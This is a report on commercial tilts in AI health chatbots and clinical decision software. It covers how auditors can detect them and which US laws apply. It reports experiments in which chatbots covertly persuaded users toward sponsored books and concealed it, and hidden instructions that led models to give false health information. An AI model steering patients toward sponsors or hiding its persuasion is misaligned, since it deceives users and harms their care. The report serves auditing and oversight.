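Retrieval can also weaken the advantage of familiar names. According to an audit cited in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, retrieved material affects small brands' chances more than the preferences a model learned in training do. A hospital could therefore give its tool a current list of generics and prices, and the little-known products on it might benefit most. Sato's team similarly suggests combining AI systems with trusted sources of drug information. But a company that got promotional material for an obscure product into the search results would benefit too.

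Artefact tells drug makers to check whether AI answers name their brand. It warns that a product that ChatGPT often cites may still be missing from a health assistant's personal recommendations if its structured clinical data is incomplete. It also points clients to software that tracks such results across several AI tools.

If a chatbot gives the wrong dose because it relied on an outdated page, patients benefit when the manufacturer publishes a clearer one. But the manufacturer has little reason to correct an answer that leaves out a rival's cheaper product.

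The evidence that publicity changes these answers is thin. The public-relations firm 5W ran more than 60 common questions five times each on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI summaries, according to EMARKETER. Well-known companies received the most citations. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for example, led among makers of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity.

5W concluded that brand prominence, advertising exposure and consumer adoption drive the citations. However, Lilly and Novo Nordisk make the best-known GLP-1 drugs, so even a model unaffected by advertising would cite them often. Some of the questions were also about companies rather than treatments, such as which company was best for diabetes drugs. And 5W has a commercial interest in persuading drug makers that publicity affects AI answers.

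### Are chatbots more commercial than web search?

A chatbot could be less commercial than a search engine. A drug maker can pay to appear at the top of search results, whereas OpenAI says advertisers cannot buy a place in ChatGPT's answers. A patient who asks a chatbot how a drug works may therefore get an explanation without a sales pitch.

But a chatbot that searches the web can pass on the influence of commercial or manipulated search rankings without showing an advertisement.

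*Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* (2024) tested two popular AI tools by asking them where to buy medicines online. Of their 124 recommendations for active online pharmacies, 44 (35.5%) led to rogue ones. The researchers thought the tactics these pharmacies use to climb search rankings might be partly responsible.

In the team's earlier study of Google results in 12 European countries, 380 of 1,920 results (19.8%) were compromised. Together, the two studies show that replacing a list of links with a written answer didn't remove the compromised links. They don't show that AI made the problem worse, because they used different searches and counted different things. Both are too old to describe current tools.

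## How can users and auditors detect a commercial tilt?

People rarely notice a commercial tilt while they are using a tool. In a 2026 shopping experiment, fewer than one in four participants whose chatbots secretly promoted certain books reported any bias. Auditors can detect a tilt more reliably by testing a tool on many cases and comparing its answers. But they usually need contracts, logs and other records that only the company holds to find out why the tool favours a product.

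### Book buyers and a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a large Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

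| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

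The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Among those who did, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Labels may have helped somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. The share fell from 61.2% without labels to 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers had planned each group's size to detect differences of about 10 points. They also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new recruits.

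Asking customers whether they were happy would not have exposed the persuasion either. Participants could trade their book for $1, and about the same share kept it in all five groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the alternatives or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so this is only an association. Still, a user who suspects a tilt should probably check how the answer describes the other options, as well as how much it praises the one it favours.

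This experiment involved books, not medicine. Choosing the wrong novel does little harm, and doctors know far more about drugs than most readers know about an unfamiliar book.

### Doctors who receive bad advice

Several medical experiments have tested whether doctors resist an AI tool's errors. None of the errors was commercial.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

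About 70% of participants consulted the AI suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some advice with errors. The 76.1% average includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases that contained them.

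Experience only partly protects clinicians from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had already rated the possible treatments. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose one of the treatments rated best 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Without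 AI, physicians chose one of these treatments 47.1% of the time, but the difference between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance.

The advice still influenced the physicians who received it. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. The effect was not clearly weaker when the recommendation was poor, but in those cases physicians often chose a similar, better treatment instead.

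Another group saw only a list of treatments to avoid. When that list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose them 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the list. As with the books, a tool may be able to steer people by discouraging the alternatives.

A rough comparison of two studies suggests that working clinicians, too, are somewhat better than chance at telling good AI advice from bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, reviewers found 115 potentially harmful AI responses. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% in total. In a separate trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reviewers judged about 92% of 1,000 urgent AI alerts safe or mostly safe, and clinicians followed 77% of them at least in part.

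In all of these studies, a doctor could use medical knowledge to recognize that the advice was poor. That knowledge gives much less protection against a tool that always picks the sponsor's pill from three suitable ones, because each recommendation is reasonable on its own.

### A chatbot that favoured tests over drugs

A tilt in a patient's chatbot can also affect a doctor who never sees the conversation. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a Chinese public hospital a chatbot to use before their appointments. The experiment covered 11,666 visits, and each doctor saw some patients with access to the chatbot and some without.

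The chatbot had no sponsor, but its advice leaned towards caution about medicines. It warned about risks in 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. It recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a developer could face legal trouble over a harmful drug but doesn't pay for an unnecessary test.

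Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the prescription rate fell by about 27 points among those who used it. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' own knowledge.

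Less prescribing may have been good for these patients, because Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe. The study is the best evidence here that a consistent lean in a chatbot's advice can affect real prescriptions, though it doesn't show that a drug advertisement would work equally well. No single conversation would have revealed the lean, because a warning about side effects is sensible on its own. Chen and colleagues found it by classifying the replies in 1,192 exchanges.

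Chen and colleagues then put the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. When the models mentioned a test, all six recommended it without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that the models would not differ so much if they were only reflecting the medical evidence. Part of the range comes from the scoring, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as a recommendation. Even so, asking several tools the same questions is an easy way to find out which ones deserve a closer look.

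### How to run a paired test

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole system a patient meets: the model, the operator's instructions, the documents the tool retrieves, the screen, and the links and buttons below the answer. Most audits so far have examined only the answers, which are the easiest part to test.

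An auditor could run a paired test of promotional text as follows:

1. Write cases in which several drugs would suit the patient. Have independent doctors agree on the list of acceptable drugs before anyone sees the tool's answers.
2. Put each case to the tool in a new conversation, once alone and once with promotional text about one of the drugs.
3. Add a third version with a neutral paragraph about the same drug, to separate the effect of sales language from that of a mere mention.
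4. Vary the order of the options, in case the tool favours whichever comes first. Three drugs can appear in six different orders.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which version produced an answer record the drug it recommends.
6. For each case, calculate how much the promoted drug's share changed, then average the changes over all the cases.

This shows whether advertising could sway a model, but not whether a company is letting it do so. To find that out, an auditor has to compare the same product with and without the sponsor. Companies sometimes provide both versions. Free users of ChatGPT can turn off advertisements, for example, so an auditor could ask the same medical questions from accounts with advertising on and off. Once the auditor had confirmed that both settings use the same model, a consistent difference in the answers would cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that advertisements don't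 influence them. Finding no difference would support the claim only for the questions and dates tested.

Auditors can also compare a tool's recommendations before and after a documented change of sponsor. Suppose a tool's developer signs a contract with Brand X's maker on 1 March, and an auditor has been testing the tool monthly since the previous autumn. If Brand X's share of recommendations rises in March, but not in a similar tool without a contract, the contract is a likely explanation. Li and Zhou used the same logic to study Practice Fusion.

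### Swapping names

A second kind of paired test keeps the medical facts the same and changes the names. The auditor calls a pill by its brand name in one version and its generic name in another, or attributes the same pill to two different manufacturers. If the recommendation changes, the name has influenced it.

Real drug names complicate this test because a model has already learned facts about them. If the auditor gives a famous brand the price of a generic, the contradiction may affect the model's answer. Invented names avoid this problem, but the auditor can't use them to detect a preference for a particular real company.

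A changed answer may also be a mistake. Wójcik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that models' results on medical tests were fragile when brand and generic names were swapped. An auditor can check for this by including questions with no commercial choice in them, such as the maximum daily dose. If the model gives different doses for the brand and its generic equivalent, the difference probably comes from an error in handling the names rather than a commercial tilt.

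### Guidelines and real prescribing

Comparing answers with a guideline catches advice that is wrong for the patient, but not a preference among acceptable drugs. Suppose 300 patients could each take any of three blood-pressure pills, and a tool recommends one of them, Brand X, to every patient. A reviewer who checks each recommendation against the guideline will approve all 300, because the guideline doesn't specify how often each pill should be recommended.

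An auditor therefore needs something else to compare the pattern with, such as real prescribing. Wanjek reports that the models in the study by Sato and colleagues often chose different products from those doctors prescribed. But manufacturers also promote drugs to doctors. If sales visits have already given Brand X 60% of the market, a tool that recommends it 60% of the time will match real prescribing and still reproduce the effect of the promotion.

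Comparing prices can help auditors detect a commercial tilt. Wójcik and colleagues suggest recording each acceptable drug's effectiveness, safety, availability, price and insurance coverage separately. If two equally available products contain the same ingredient and the tool nearly always names the more expensive one, the preference is hard to explain medically. If the favoured drug is easier to take or has better evidence behind it, reasonable doctors might also prefer it, and the auditor should say so.

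### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose an auditor wants to detect the average effect in the advertising experiment by Omar and colleagues, where the advertised drug's share rose from 35% to 47.6%. For two separate groups of answers, the usual approximate formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the drug's shares without and with the advertisement, and n is the number of independent answers needed in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

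- From 35% to 47.6%: n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) ÷ 0.0159, or roughly 240 answers in each group.
- From 35% to 37%: n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2331) ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,000 in each group.

The second effect is about a sixth as large, but detecting it takes nearly 40 times as many answers because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A sponsor might pay for a two-point rise that a small audit would almost certainly miss.

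The auditor can't reach 240 by asking about one patient 240 times, because those answers wouldn't be independent. If the model recommends the same drug every time, the answers after the first add almost no information.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective number = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In this formula, m is the number of answers per case, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one case are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (identical). With 33 cases, 20 answers to each and a ρ of 0.5, the auditor has 660 answers but an effective number of about 63. Repeating the same 33 cases more times cannot raise the effective number above 66.

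Pairing makes better use of the cases because it compares the same patient with and without the advertisement. The number of cases needed then depends on the advertisement's average effect and how much that effect varies between patients. If the effect averages 12.6 points with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the auditor repeats each case often enough to measure its two shares accurately, the number needed is (2.8 × 25 ÷ 12.6)², or about 31. An average effect of 2 points with the same variation would require 1,225 cases. Smaller effects probably vary less, and with a standard deviation of 10 points, 196 cases would be enough.

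*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the audit of shopping advice, handled repeated responses properly by basing its margins of error on the 117 underlying questions rather than the 1,536 responses it collected. It also shows why one user can't learn much by asking twice. When the researchers repeated a question to ChatGPT, the two answers shared on average only 18% of their recommended products, though inconsistent product names made this figure somewhat too low. A patient who gets Brand X today and a rival tomorrow has probably just seen ordinary variation.

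If an auditor doesn't know which company is the sponsor and tests 200 drugs at the 5% significance level, about ten will be false alarms even if the tool is fair. Retesting those ten on new cases should leave about one or none.

### Following the links

Wójcik and colleagues give the example of two chatbots that both advise a patient to see a clinician. One shows several ways to get care. The other places a booking button for its owner's clinic under the answer and carries the conversation into the booking form. Patients who want a different clinic have to search for it themselves. An audit of the text would give the two chatbots the same score.

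To check whether a tool steers users to its owner's services, an auditor would follow every link and button and record where each leads, who owns the destination, which option is preselected and how many steps a purchase takes. The auditor would then try to reach an equally suitable outside provider and count those steps too. If the owner's clinic takes one tap to reach and a comparable clinic nearby takes eight, the tool favours the owner even if its advice is sound.

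There may be a good reason for the difference. The owner's clinic could be the only one in the area that accepts the patient's insurance, or using it could spare the patient repeat tests. Wójcik and colleagues would therefore count a referral as favouring the owner only if an equally appropriate service was available to the patient and the tool didn't show it.

Amazon is an obvious company to test this way. It offers medical consultations, prescribes weight-loss drugs and can deliver them from its own pharmacy. According to its documentation, clinicians send prescriptions to whichever pharmacy the patient chooses. An auditor could check whether choosing another pharmacy is as easy as choosing Amazon's.

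The links can also contradict what the text tells patients about safety, as happened in at least one case in the 2024 study of AI tools and online pharmacies.

The proposal to audit whole systems is still untested. Wójcik and colleagues found only five studies with direct evidence on health chatbots' answers or interfaces, and none showed a tool steering patients towards its owner or sponsor. One of the paper's listed affiliations is LUX MED, a Polish healthcare company, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would cover.

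### What tests of the product can miss

Many researchers test models through an API because it is quicker and easier to control than a consumer website. The shopping audit sent each question to the consumer version of ChatGPT or Gemini, then to the API within a third of a second of capturing the answer. On average, ChatGPT's consumer version and API shared only 12% of the websites they cited, and in 61% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT's API was also more likely to cite manufacturers' sites.

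ChatGPT's website didn't disclose which model logged-out visitors were using, so the two versions may have run on different models. Either way, an API test can miss a tilt in the consumer product or find one that the product doesn't have.

Cited sources don't show everything the model retrieved either. In the ChatGPT API, a search returned about 37 pages on average, but the final answer cited about three. An auditor who sees only those three can't tell whether the rest were mostly promotional.

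Personalisation is hard to test because good experimental practice removes it. The shopping researchers used a new browser profile for every ChatGPT and Gemini question, stayed logged out and kept no history. This made the answers comparable but would have hidden any tilt that depended on a user's past chats. An auditor could create accounts with realistic medical histories or ask patients to share their own conversations. Both would take longer, and the second would raise privacy concerns.

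A tilt can also be temporary. If a sponsor's instruction is active for ten days in a 90-day quarter, an auditor who tests on one random day has an 11% chance of catching it. With weekly tests, at least one would always fall within those ten days, but each test would need enough cases to detect the effect. Wójcik and colleagues advise recording the date, location, account type and software version with every answer, so that a later auditor can tell whether the product has changed.

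A dishonest vendor might prepare a special version for auditors, so auditors should use ordinary accounts where they can. The government alleged that Practice Fusion deceived the body that certified its software.

Finally, auditors can learn little about intent from a model's answers. A model might favour Brand X because its operator sold the preference, because its training text mentioned the brand often, or because Brand X suits more patients. Paired tests and price comparisons can make the last explanation less likely, but they can't distinguish a paid instruction from a habit learned in training if both produce the same answers.

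### Contracts, instructions, logs and whistle-blowers

A contract can show what a sponsor bought and whether its payments depend on sales, but it can also mislead. Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue disclaimed any promotion of Purdue's products, and investigators needed the companies' internal emails to prove what the alerts were for.

Auditors can detect a tilt faster by reading the operator's standing instructions to the model. In a study that Wójcik and colleagues cite, hidden instructions alone led general-purpose models to give false health information in 88 of 100 test answers. An instruction to discuss Brand X first would be plain evidence of a tilt. But an instruction to prefer once-daily pills looks harmless unless the auditor knows that Brand X is the only once-daily pill. Auditors would therefore need to read the instructions alongside the contracts. They would also need dated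 copies of the instructions, because an operator can change them in minutes.

Logs can show what real users received. A complete log would record the instructions the AI was given, the documents it retrieved, its answer, and the links and buttons on the screen. It would also capture personalised and temporary tilts, which an outsider's test accounts can miss. If researchers can link the logs to medical records, as Chen and colleagues did, they can investigate whether the advice changed treatment. These conversations are among the most private that people have with software, so a company has good reason to restrict access, though it could also use privacy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

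Employees can tell an auditor where to look. Two Medco pharmacists helped start the investigation of the company's drug switching, and a whistle-blower's lawsuit began the Modernizing Medicine case. At Practice Fusion, an employee warned a colleague in 2014 about sponsors' influence on clinical decisions, but nothing in the public record suggests that the warning reached investigators at the time.

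Internal records can also miss a commercial tilt. If a model learned from years of publicity to prefer Brand X, there may be no contract, instruction or email about it, and the preference would show up only in the model's answers.

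## Which existing laws cover sponsor influence on medical software and AI?

Congress has passed no law specifically about companies that pay to influence medical software. Prosecutors have relied mainly on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which applies when someone pays for a recommendation and a federal health programme may pay for the recommended product. The statute doesn't cover a model that favours a brand only because its training text mentioned the brand often, because nobody paid for that preference. A separate federal rule requires certified health record software to show who funded certain decision tools, but the government is repealing that requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

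### What counts as a kickback

The Anti-Kickback Statute dates from 1972. Prictor quotes the part that applies to recipients, and a parallel clause applies to the company that pays. To convict either one, prosecutors must prove four things:

- Someone gave or took remuneration, which means anything of value. Cash counts, and so does free software.
- The payment was in return for buying, ordering or recommending a product, or for arranging its purchase. Several appeals courts have held that one such purpose is enough, even if the money also paid for real work.
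- A federal programme such as Medicare or Medicaid might pay for the product.
- The defendant acted knowingly and wilfully. Since 2010, prosecutors haven't had to show that the defendant knew about this particular statute, but they generally have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

The maximum penalty for an individual is ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the advice was bad or that a patient came to harm.

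The statute exempts properly disclosed discounts, which is why drug makers can pay rebates. Regulations also protect contracts for services if the price is fair and doesn't depend on how much business the services bring in. Telling doctors about a payment does not by itself make it legal.

### A banner, an alert and an instruction

Suppose the maker of Brand X, the made-up blood-pressure pill, pays a software company $50,000 to run a labelled banner beside the prescribing window for three months. Both companies know what they are doing, money has changed hands, and Medicare covers the pill. But prosecutors would have a weak case, because the software company has sold space without recommending anything, and the fee is the same whether or not doctors prescribe Brand X. The case would be much stronger if the maker paid $30 for every Brand X prescription.

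A 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago helps advertisers. The court overturned the conviction of Mark Sorensen, whose company had paid marketing firms to advertise orthopaedic braces and send doctors prefilled prescription forms. The court reasoned that the firms had no power over the doctors, who declined most of the requests.

In the second arrangement, the maker pays $500,000 for an alert that recommends treatment with Brand X. The maker's marketing staff choose the blood pressure at which the alert fires, and both companies circulate forecasts of extra prescriptions. This arrangement probably meets all four elements. The alert is a recommendation, and the forecasts show that the payment was meant to increase prescriptions.

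According to Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government’s Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), the government treated the marketing department's involvement and the alert's conflict with clinical guidelines as proof that the Purdue deal was mainly commercial. The law firm advised vendors to define what marketing staff may do, stop measuring an alert's success by sales, and have independent clinical and legal reviewers check its evidence. A sponsored alert that followed this advice would be harder to prosecute, but the payment could still be illegal if one of its purposes was to generate prescriptions.

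A vendor might cite the Sorensen ruling to argue that doctors are free to ignore an alert, just as they are free to ignore a marketing firm's fax. Prosecutors could answer that a doctor recognises the fax as a sales pitch but takes an alert in the medical record for clinical advice. No court had to choose between these arguments in the Practice Fusion case, because the company admitted its conduct and Purdue pleaded guilty.

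In the third arrangement, the maker pays the operator of an AI tool $1 million a year, and the operator instructs the model to discuss Brand X first whenever several drugs are suitable. This looks more like the alert than the banner, because the operator has sold a place in the advice itself. The statute isn't limited to recommendations to doctors, so it could also apply to a chatbot for patients. A written instruction would be good evidence of intent.

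Intent is much harder to prove if nobody wrote such an instruction. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Healthcare Probes of AI Tools Rooted in Purdue Pharma Case* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that tracks how doctors respond to its alerts and adjusts the wording to get a different result. If the operator rewards the system for clicks on sponsored drugs, it may learn to favour Brand X even though no employee decided that it should. Prosecutors could still look for emails about the system's design or forecasts of the sponsor's return.

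All three examples depend on federal money. If a tool's users had only private insurance, the statute wouldn't apply. A 2018 law extends kickback rules to private insurance, but it covers only laboratories, addiction treatment facilities and recovery homes. Some states have broader laws.

### What the False Claims Act adds

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A claim that results from an illegal kickback counts as false. The government can therefore sue a software vendor or a drug maker over prescriptions even if the doctors and pharmacies involved acted honestly.

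Civil cases are also easier to prove than criminal ones. The government needs only to show that its account is more likely true than not, and reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. Industry lawyers told Bloomberg Law that they expect more civil than criminal enforcement against AI vendors.

Courts disagree about what "results from" means. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia requires only a link between the kickback and the claim. In 2025 the court in Boston joined two others in requiring proof that the claim would not have happened without the kickback. That standard is harder to meet when software shifts only a small share of prescriptions, because most of them would have been written anyway.

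Li and Zhou estimated that doctors who used Practice Fusion had 5.9% more claims for extended-release opioids than they otherwise would have, which means about one in 18 of their claims (5.9 of every 105.9) was extra. Suppose doctors who saw a similar alert generated $100 million in Medicare claims for the promoted drug. If a link between the kickback and the claims is enough, the government could argue that all $100 million was tainted and demand triple that amount, $300 million. Under the stricter test, it could seek about $5.6 million, tripled to $16.7 million, and the vendor would argue that nobody can tell which prescriptions were extra. The government can sometimes avoid having to identify them by arguing that someone falsely certified compliance with the kickback law.

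Private citizens can also bring these suits on the government's behalf and, according to Prictor, receive up to 30% of the money recovered if they succeed. An engineer who had seen the model's instructions would have better evidence than almost any outsider. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that such suits are unconstitutional, though appeals courts had previously rejected that view.

### Subpoenas about AI in health records

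In January 2024, Bloomberg Law reported that the Justice Department had begun subpoenaing drug makers and digital health companies about AI in patients' records. Its three sources said the investigators wanted to know whether the technology was helping companies break anti-kickback and false-claims laws. Two of the sources said the questions were general, which suggested that prosecutors were still working out a strategy.

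Jaime Jones, a defence lawyer at Sidley Austin, had seen civil demands about "algorithms and prompts" that might lead to excessive or unnecessary care. In 2019, Merck disclosed a subpoena related to electronic medical records, as did AstraZeneca in 2020 and GSK in 2023. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and these disclosures concerned medical records in general, so they don't show that any of the companies used AI improperly. The department had announced no resolution with any of them when Bloomberg Law published its report.

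Owen Foster, the former prosecutor who led the Practice Fusion investigation, now represents whistle-blowers. He thinks AI could do more harm than the opioid alerts did, because software that rewrites its own alerts can show them to doctors before anyone has reviewed them. Manny Abascal, who represented a vendor that Foster's office pursued, predicted that false-claims investigations of AI would be "a 2027, 2028 problem".

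### When the FDA treats advice as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but since 2016 the law has excluded decision support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information of the kind doctors ordinarily discuss, such as test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

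The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The main change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

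Under that condition, the FDA's new leniency doesn't seem to cover software that names only Brand X when three blood-pressure pills would suit the patient. But the vendor could list all three with Brand X at the top, because the FDA accepts a "prioritized list" of treatment options and its guidance doesn't require the order to be free of commercial influence.

An alert like Purdue's might well qualify for the exclusion too, since it used pain scores and offered doctors a list of options. The vendor would have to explain the basis for the advice, and the FDA recommends describing how the software was developed, the data behind it and the studies that tested it, but doesn't mention disclosing who paid. The FDA also expects the medical information behind the advice to include everything material, and a list that ignored the national opioid guideline arguably doesn't meet that expectation.

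Software that gives recommendations to patients remains a device, whatever the basis for those recommendations. But other FDA policies exempt many low-risk health apps, and whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its developer says it is for. A tool that always picked the sponsor's pill from three suitable ones could pass even a full device review, because the review would examine whether the software was safe and effective.

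### When software becomes drug promotion

The FDA also requires manufacturers' promotion of prescription drugs to be truthful, consistent with the drug's approved label and balanced about its risks. The January guidance leaves open how these rules apply to decision support, because it excludes labelling questions about software that a drug maker distributes itself or through others.

A 2023 FDA draft guidance treats what a drug maker's software shows its users as drug labelling if the content supplements or explains the drug's use. For example, if Brand X's maker released an app that helped doctors choose a dose, the FDA could regulate the app's advice much as it would a printed brochure. The same reasoning would probably apply to an alert that the maker wrote and paid a medical records company to display.

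The draft does not apply to software that a third party develops and distributes independently. The FDA took a similar position on websites in a 2014 draft guidance. Under that guidance, a manufacturer is generally responsible for content on an outside site if it writes or influences that content, but generally not if it gives the site money and has no control over the content.

Promotion rules also restrict false claims more than they restrict instructions to put Brand X first in an answer. The statement "Brand X lowers blood pressure and needs only one dose a day" may be accurate and carry every required warning, and the FDA doesn't require the manufacturer to disclose that it paid for the drug's position. Disease awareness advertisements that name no drug generally fall outside the drug-advertising rules.

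### The rule that made vendors show who paid

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take full part in some Medicare programmes. To be certified, software must support "source attributes", facts about where a piece of decision support came from.

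Funding disclosure was required before AI became a concern. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) shows that certified software already had to let users review the citation behind a piece of advice, its developer, its funding source and its release date. However, ONC certified the record system, not each alert inside it, so a system could have a working field for the funding source without anyone checking that a particular alert's entry was complete or truthful.

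A 2024 ONC rule greatly extended the list, and the new requirements applied from January 2025. The rule divided decision support into two types. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that predictive tools, which would include most AI, learn relationships from training data. Evidence-based tools, such as ordinary alerts, apply a guideline or study. ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) lists 13 attributes for evidence-based tools and 31 for predictive ones.

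ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) limits the funding attribute for evidence-based tools to the "funding source of the technical implementation." That would include a drug maker that paid a vendor to build an alert, but probably not one that paid for the clinical trials behind the alert.

Vendors had to supply this information only for tools that came with their certified product. According to a separate ONC guide, *Decision support interventions*, these included another company's predictive tool if the vendor supplied it as part of the product. If a hospital contracted directly with an AI company and linked its tool to patients' records, the record vendor probably had no duty to find out who funded the tool. Hospitals could also restrict which staff saw the attributes.

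In October 2026 ONC issued a further rule, HTI-5, that removes most of this. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. The original proposal would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026), which compared the information about AI tools to a nutrition label. The final rule still removed this information. It eliminated 14 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

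The 31 attributes for predictive tools, and the duty to manage those tools' risks, end on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Ordinary alerts may also lose their funding disclosure. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) lists the removal of the entire paragraph on source attributes, which contains those for both predictive tools and ordinary alerts, though the article describes the change as one about predictive tools.

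ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the label during care and that the cost of providing it discouraged investment. It estimated that the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI, would save $1.55 billion. According to Nonalgorithmic, most people who commented on the label opposed removing it. Some replied that it was mainly read by the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, which is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians.

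ONC also said that safe algorithms are a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA's guidance doesn't call for disclosure of funding, and the discrimination rule concerns whether a tool treats patients differently by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. From 28 December, a hospital that wants to know who paid for an AI tool will generally have to ask for that information in its contract.

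### Payments to doctors, but not to software companies

Open Payments is a public federal database where drug and device makers must report payments to physicians, teaching hospitals and, since 2021, physician assistants, nurse practitioners and some other advanced practice nurses. They don't have to report payments to software vendors.

A manufacturer would normally have to report buying a doctor a $20 lunch, but not paying a software vendor $1 million for an alert. Manufacturers must also report some indirect payments, including money they direct an intermediary to pass on to a doctor, but that requirement probably wouldn't cover fees that merely help a vendor give its software away.

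### The FTC and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. Under the FTC's 2015 policy on advertising formats, an advertisement can be deceptive because it looks like independent content, even if its claims about the product are true. A chatbot that recommended Brand X for money without telling its users would probably be deceptive under this policy.

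The FTC can also hold companies to their own statements. OpenAI and OpenEvidence both say that advertisers can't influence their answers. If either statement turned out to be false, the FTC could argue that the company had misled users about why they should trust the answers, without needing to show that a patient had received the wrong drug. The FTC can demand internal documents, which would let it check whether the company keeps advertising separate from its answers. Users can't check this themselves.

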